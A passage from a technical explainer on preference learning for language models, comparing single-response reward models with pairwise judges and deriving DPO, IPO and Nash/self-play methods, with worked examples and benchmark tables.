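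For each pair, the model writes four critiques of the chosen response and four of the rejected one, without seeing the two together. A critique of the chosen response earns +1 if the score it gives is above the rejected response's average, and −1 otherwise. A critique of the rejected response earns +1 if its score is below the chosen response's average, and −1 otherwise. Suppose the chosen response gets scores of 8, 7, 7 and 6, for an average of 7, and the rejected one gets 7, 6, 6 and 5, for an average of 6. The critiques that gave the chosen response a 6 and the rejected response a 7 each earn −1, and the other six earn +1. When labelers marked the winner as "much better", a critique's score has to differ from the other response's average by more than one point, in the right direction, to earn +1.

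The researchers first used the Bradley-Terry model more directly, rewarding each critique by the predicted probability that the chosen response wins. Training collapsed because the reward kept rising as the scores moved apart, even after their order was right, and the model pushed them to the extremes. The ±1 rule removes that incentive once a score is on the correct side of the average.

They compared three kinds of model built on Qwen3-32B and trained on the same 21,000 pairs:

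| Model | Accuracy on RM-Bench | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| Pairwise judge | 84.3% | 71.1% |
| IRPM | 79.6% | 74.6% |

IRPM and the pairwise judge perform about equally well on average, and both clearly outperform the Bradley-Terry model. Since IRPM also reasons before answering but scores responses without comparing them, much of the usual advantage of pairwise judges may come from this reasoning. However, IRPM's scores are coarse enough that it gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of pairs across the benchmarks. Averaging two scores per response reduced ties to 2.3%.

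Song and colleagues then used the judges to train Qwen2.5-7B on general questions and tested it on parts of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. Training with IRPM raised accuracy from 47.9% to 54.0%, more than training with a Bradley-Terry reward model or the pairwise judge RRM. For a group of eight responses, IRPM needed eight calls per prompt and RRM needed 32. Averaging four IRPM scores per response used as much computation as the pairwise judges and raised accuracy to 56.6%, which was also higher than with RM-R1, another pairwise judge.

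*ArenaRL* lacks this equal-compute test, in which single scores did better. But the judges had different training data, and the benchmark questions have right answers. A judge can often recognize a wrong physics answer without seeing another one, but it may need the comparison more when choosing between two polite notes.

Judging with IRPM took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 with RM-R1. This saved 61 hours of reinforcement learning, though training the judge took 22 extra hours.

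### Single scores for images

*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang et al., 2026) describes a similar design for images. Its Thinking Reward Model writes a checklist for each prompt and image, answers each item yes or no, then gives a score. The model learned this procedure from about 48,000 annotated examples and was then trained further on about 4,000 preference pairs.

They had the same problem with a Bradley-Terry reward, which drove scores towards the two ends of the scale. They instead give a reward of 1 when a score beats the other image's average by a set margin and 0 otherwise, so widening the gap further does not increase the reward. The pairs raised accuracy on two image benchmarks from 70.1% to 71.2% and from 65.8% to 67.9%. Most of the improvement over the original model, which scored 58.9% and 59.4%, had already come from the annotated examples.

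Results from the Thinking Reward Model also suggest that single scores don't inevitably bunch together. When Bai and colleagues used it to train an image editor, the spread of scores within a group fell by 14.9% over 300 steps. With EditScore, a single-response scorer eight times as large, the spread fell by 50.5%. But the two editors scored 4.52 and 4.51 on one benchmark, so the wider spread brought little benefit in that experiment.

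No published test compares the Thinking Reward Model with all-pairs win rates, but both have been used to train FLUX.1-dev. The Thinking Reward Model raised its GenEval score from 66 to 73, and Pref-GRPO, which uses all-pairs win rates, raised it from 62.9 to 70.5. The starting scores differ because the test conditions differed, and the training prompts were also different. The gains of about 7 and 7.6 points are close enough that the choice may depend more on which judge is available than on whether it scores one image or compares two.

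## Training on comparisons without a reward score

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without the scalar reward that all the methods so far produce. It needs no separate reward model, but it still assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### Deriving the DPO loss

For a given reward, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by a total, $Z(x)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use this formula in reverse. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for some reward, that reward must be

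$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. With $w$ for the winner and $l$ for the loser, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels:

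$$r(x,w) - r(x,l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)}.$$

Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)}\right).$$

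This is the usual reward-model loss, with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward network's score. Training needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to two existing responses, so it requires no critic and no new responses. Each step makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, and the update is strongest when the policy's implied scores rank the loser above the winner.

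The small policy that chooses between wedding notes A and B has $\pi(A) = \sigma(\theta)$. If the reference policy writes both equally often and β is 1, the loss for a label favouring A is $-\log\sigma(\theta)$. At $\theta = 0$, the loss is 0.69 and the gradient is −0.5. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves $\theta$ to 0.5, which raises A's probability to 62% and lowers the loss to 0.47. The next step is smaller, at 0.38, and raises A's probability to 71%.

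If one label in four favours B, the opposing updates cancel at $\beta\theta = \ln 3$. A's final probability is then 75% with β = 1 and 90% with β = 0.5. Reinforcement learning with a perfectly fitted reward model would have the same optimal policy.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods have the same optimal policy even when the labels don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as a finite best fit exists. DPO therefore has the same trouble with cyclic preferences and with people who want different things. The reward's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect DPO, because it cancels along with $Z(x)$.

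The DPO loss measures how much the policy has shifted towards the preferred response relative to the reference policy, so it can fall while the rejected response is still more likely. Suppose the rejected response B is 100 times as likely as the preferred response A under the reference policy, A's reward is 0.5 higher, and β is 0.2. The ideal policy multiplies A's odds against B by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, which leaves B about eight times as likely as A. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the two methods are equivalent only if preferred responses are more likely than rejected ones under the ideal policy. That condition seems unnecessary, since the substitution above is valid whichever response is more likely, and PPO with the same reward and β would have the same eight-to-one target. The example is better evidence that β can be too large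 for a poor reference policy than that DPO and RLHF differ.

### When one response always wins

If every label favours A, no finite $\theta$ minimises the DPO loss, and A's probability approaches 100% whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model. This matters because unanimous labels are common. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a policy over three responses, with one comparison per pair and one response winning both of its comparisons. The DPO policy learned to always choose that response at every penalty strength they tried.

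Reward models have the same problem, but early stopping or a penalty on large scores keeps the gaps between their scores finite, so the KL penalty still works during reinforcement learning. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model, although developers can also stop DPO early.

Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximises the policy's win rate against the responses in the dataset, minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\tau$. It doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model. For each pair, the loss is

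$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

DPO always widens the gap, while IPO moves it towards $1/(2\tau)$ and narrows it if it goes past that value. With unanimous labels for A, the final probability of A is 62% at $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% at $\tau = 0.1$, so the penalty keeps its effect. If one label in four favours B, the best gap halves to $1/(4\tau)$. The tests of IPO in that paper used only three or four possible responses, so they illustrate the mathematics but don't show how much IPO helps a language model.

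Both losses also leave the absolute probabilities of the responses undetermined. Suppose the data compare only A and B, and the best ratio between them is two to one. A policy that writes A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% fits perfectly, but so does one with 6%, 3% and 91%. If the reference policy wrote each a third of the time, the second policy has made both labeled responses less likely and shifted probability to C, which nobody compared. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) notes that several projects have seen DPO lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses. A developer can catch this by tracking the log-probabilities of the preferred responses as well as the gap between preferred and rejected ones.

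### A policy that no rival beats on average

IPO measures win rates against a fixed set of responses. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead look for a policy that holds its own against any rival. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$, according to a pairwise judge. The goal is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

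One way to train on comparisons without a reward score is to set up a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no rival beats more than half the time.

The earlier three-way cycle, in which two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, shows what this adds. If a policy writes the three responses with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, a rival that always writes the same response wins this often:

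| Rival always writes | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A | 1/2 + (b − c)/6 |
| B | 1/2 + (c − a)/6 |
| C | 1/2 + (a − b)/6 |

The three win rates always average one half, so unless they are equal, at least one rival wins more than half the time. They are equal only when $a = b = c$, so the solution is to write each response a third of the time.

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each about two-thirds of the time. DPO gives the three responses equal implied rewards, so the trained policy stays the same as the reference policy. If that policy writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, a policy that always writes C wins 62% of comparisons against it.

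Munos and colleagues add that the equilibrium changes smoothly as the population changes. Suppose 34% of labelers rank the responses A, B, C, 33% rank them B, C, A, and 33% rank them C, A, B. A reward model would score A slightly highest, and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty would eventually write only A, although 66% of people prefer C to it. The equilibrium policy would write A, B and C 34%, 32% and 34% of the time, close to the even split it would have if the three groups were the same size. A KL penalty narrows the difference between the two methods. With β = 0.05 and a reference policy that writes each response equally often, the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty would write A about 43% of the time.

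### Finding the equilibrium by self-play

Training two policies against each other takes extra memory and is often unstable. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that one policy playing against itself is enough, because both players face the same game. Each response's reward is its win rate against the policy's other responses, as in the all-pairs methods for GRPO. Those methods are close to self-play, although the proof doesn't cover GRPO's normalisation. Swamy and colleagues tested the idea on simulated control tasks, not language models.

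Their guarantee covers the average of all the policies from training, not the last one. In the three-way cycle, a policy that writes A too often gives C a high win rate. Training then makes C common, which favours B, and once B is common, A is favoured again. Using the average policy would mean keeping every past version of the language model and picking one at random for each response, which would be impractical.

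Munos and colleagues deal with this by comparing the policy's responses with those from a blend of the current and reference policies. They prove that the last policy then converges, assuming exact updates and a separate probability for every response. They also trained summarisation models against different opponents and had PaLM 2 Large compare the results with a policy trained on a reward model:

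| Opponent during training | Win rate against the reward-model policy |
|---|---|
| The starting model | 14.8% |
| The current policy | 48.9% |
| A blend with 12.5% weight on the starting model | 59.8% |

The blend in the last row was the best of six, and the others ranged from 28.4% to 56.1%. Munos and colleagues say the experiment wasn't meant to show that their approach is better, since the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality. The results are clearer evidence against using a weak, fixed opponent.

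Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, avoid PPO as well. In each round, the policy $\pi_t$ writes $K$ responses per prompt and a judge compares them all. The next policy then minimises

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2,$$

where $\hat P$ is the response's win rate among the $K$ samples and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. A response that wins more than half its comparisons has to become more likely. Each response has its own target, so the loss doesn't reward lowering a winner and a loser together.

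Wu and colleagues limited the compute needed to compare every pair by using a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose by more than 11 points for both Mistral 7B, which reached 28.5%, and Llama 3 8B, which reached 38.8%. As with the control-task method, the theoretical guarantee applies to the average policy.

### When a separate reward model does better

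Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO for controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, on models of up to six billion parameters. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, explain why results can go either way. They first assume unlimited data and perfect training, so that the only limits are what the reward model and the policy can represent:

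| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the ideal policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | equally good |
| yes | no | reward model plus RL is at least as good, sometimes better |
| no | yes | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| no | no | equal if both have the same limits, otherwise either can win |

In the second case, DPO does worse because it uses the policy's limited capacity to match the labels, which may not give the highest reward. In the third case, the reward model discards information that the policy could have used.

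A separate reward model also works better than direct policy training when data is limited and the true reward is simple. In Shi and colleagues' example, a response has two tokens and the reward is the sum of a score for each. A reward model only has to learn that sum, but a policy has to choose the first token before writing the second. Its probability for the first token must therefore also reflect the likely value of what follows, which is harder to learn.

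If only $k$ of $d$ features affect the first token's score, the reward model's error after $n$ comparisons is at most about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, while the policy's error is at least about $d/n$. With $k = 10$, $d = 2{,}048$ and 1,000 comparisons, these bounds are 0.28 and 2.0, ignoring constants. They meet at about 55,000 comparisons, though a slower method of fitting the reward model would keep its bound below the policy's.

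In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, Shi and colleagues found that learning a reward was more efficient, as the theory predicts. But they used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and a simpler algorithm than PPO. The theory may explain results on larger models, such as those in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which Shi and colleagues cite as evidence that reward modelling plus reinforcement learning can outperform DPO. However, it can't predict the size of the difference.

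The starting model can matter as much as the method. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO with an objective it calls "direct reward" on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. These are the win rates against each family's original instruction-tuned model, excluding ties:

| Method | Starting model | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | instruction-tuned | 46.9% | 47.1% |
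| Direct reward | instruction-tuned | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| DPO | supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward | supervised fine-tuning | 73.8% | 75.9% |

DPO has both the best and the worst result for Qwen, so a developer who tried it from only one starting model could easily reach the wrong conclusion. The two methods were never compared directly, so small differences between their results mean little.

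### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

Comparing DPO with PPO usually means changing both the loss and the data, since DPO trains on fixed pairs and PPO on fresh responses. Online DPO separates these two changes by applying the DPO loss to fresh pairs. The policy generates two responses, a person or a judge picks one, and training continues on that label.

Fresh pairs reveal mistakes that the original dataset couldn't contain. If the policy has moved towards the uncompared note C, C will start to appear in the comparisons. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and reward modelling plus reinforcement learning when the reward model and the policy have the same limits. But if only the policy is limited, fresh pairs don't always let online DPO match reinforcement learning. In their experiments with an exact reward, reinforcement learning's lead over online DPO also grew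 with the scale of the reward.

Online DPO is more complex than the original method because it has to generate responses during training. People are too slow to label them all, so it usually needs a judge or a reward model. Munos and colleagues note that IPO on newly generated pairs approximates a Nash equilibrium, which makes it a form of self-play too.

### Which to use in practice

DPO or IPO suits a developer who has a good set of preference pairs, one model to train and little computing power for generating responses. Neither method requires rescaling rewards or training a critic. The pairs should resemble the policy's responses, ideally because the starting model generated them. If the policy's responses stop resembling them, new pairs will probably help more than further passes through the old ones.

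A separate reward model is more useful when the developer wants to keep scoring new responses. *DDO-RM* (2026) points out that the same model can score many candidates, and it can also filter data or help train another policy. The reward model's errors affect all these uses, so the developer needs to check its accuracy, calibration and spread, which can be skipped for a single DPO run.

Scalar rewards are also easier to combine with automatic checks such as tests. Suppose a coding assistant should write code that passes its tests and explain it clearly. In reinforcement learning, the developer can score the explanation's clarity, add 1 if the code passes, and adjust the balance later without collecting new labels. In DPO, each pair contains just a winner and a loser, whether only one program works or one explanation is slightly clearer. The developer can weight the first kind of pair more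 heavily, but has to choose that weight when preparing the data.

Recent training recipes, such as those for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* and *Seed1.5-Thinking*, often combine the two approaches by using comparisons to produce rewards. A developer can also start with DPO on existing pairs and move to reinforcement learning once a judge or reward model is reliable enough to score the policy's new responses.
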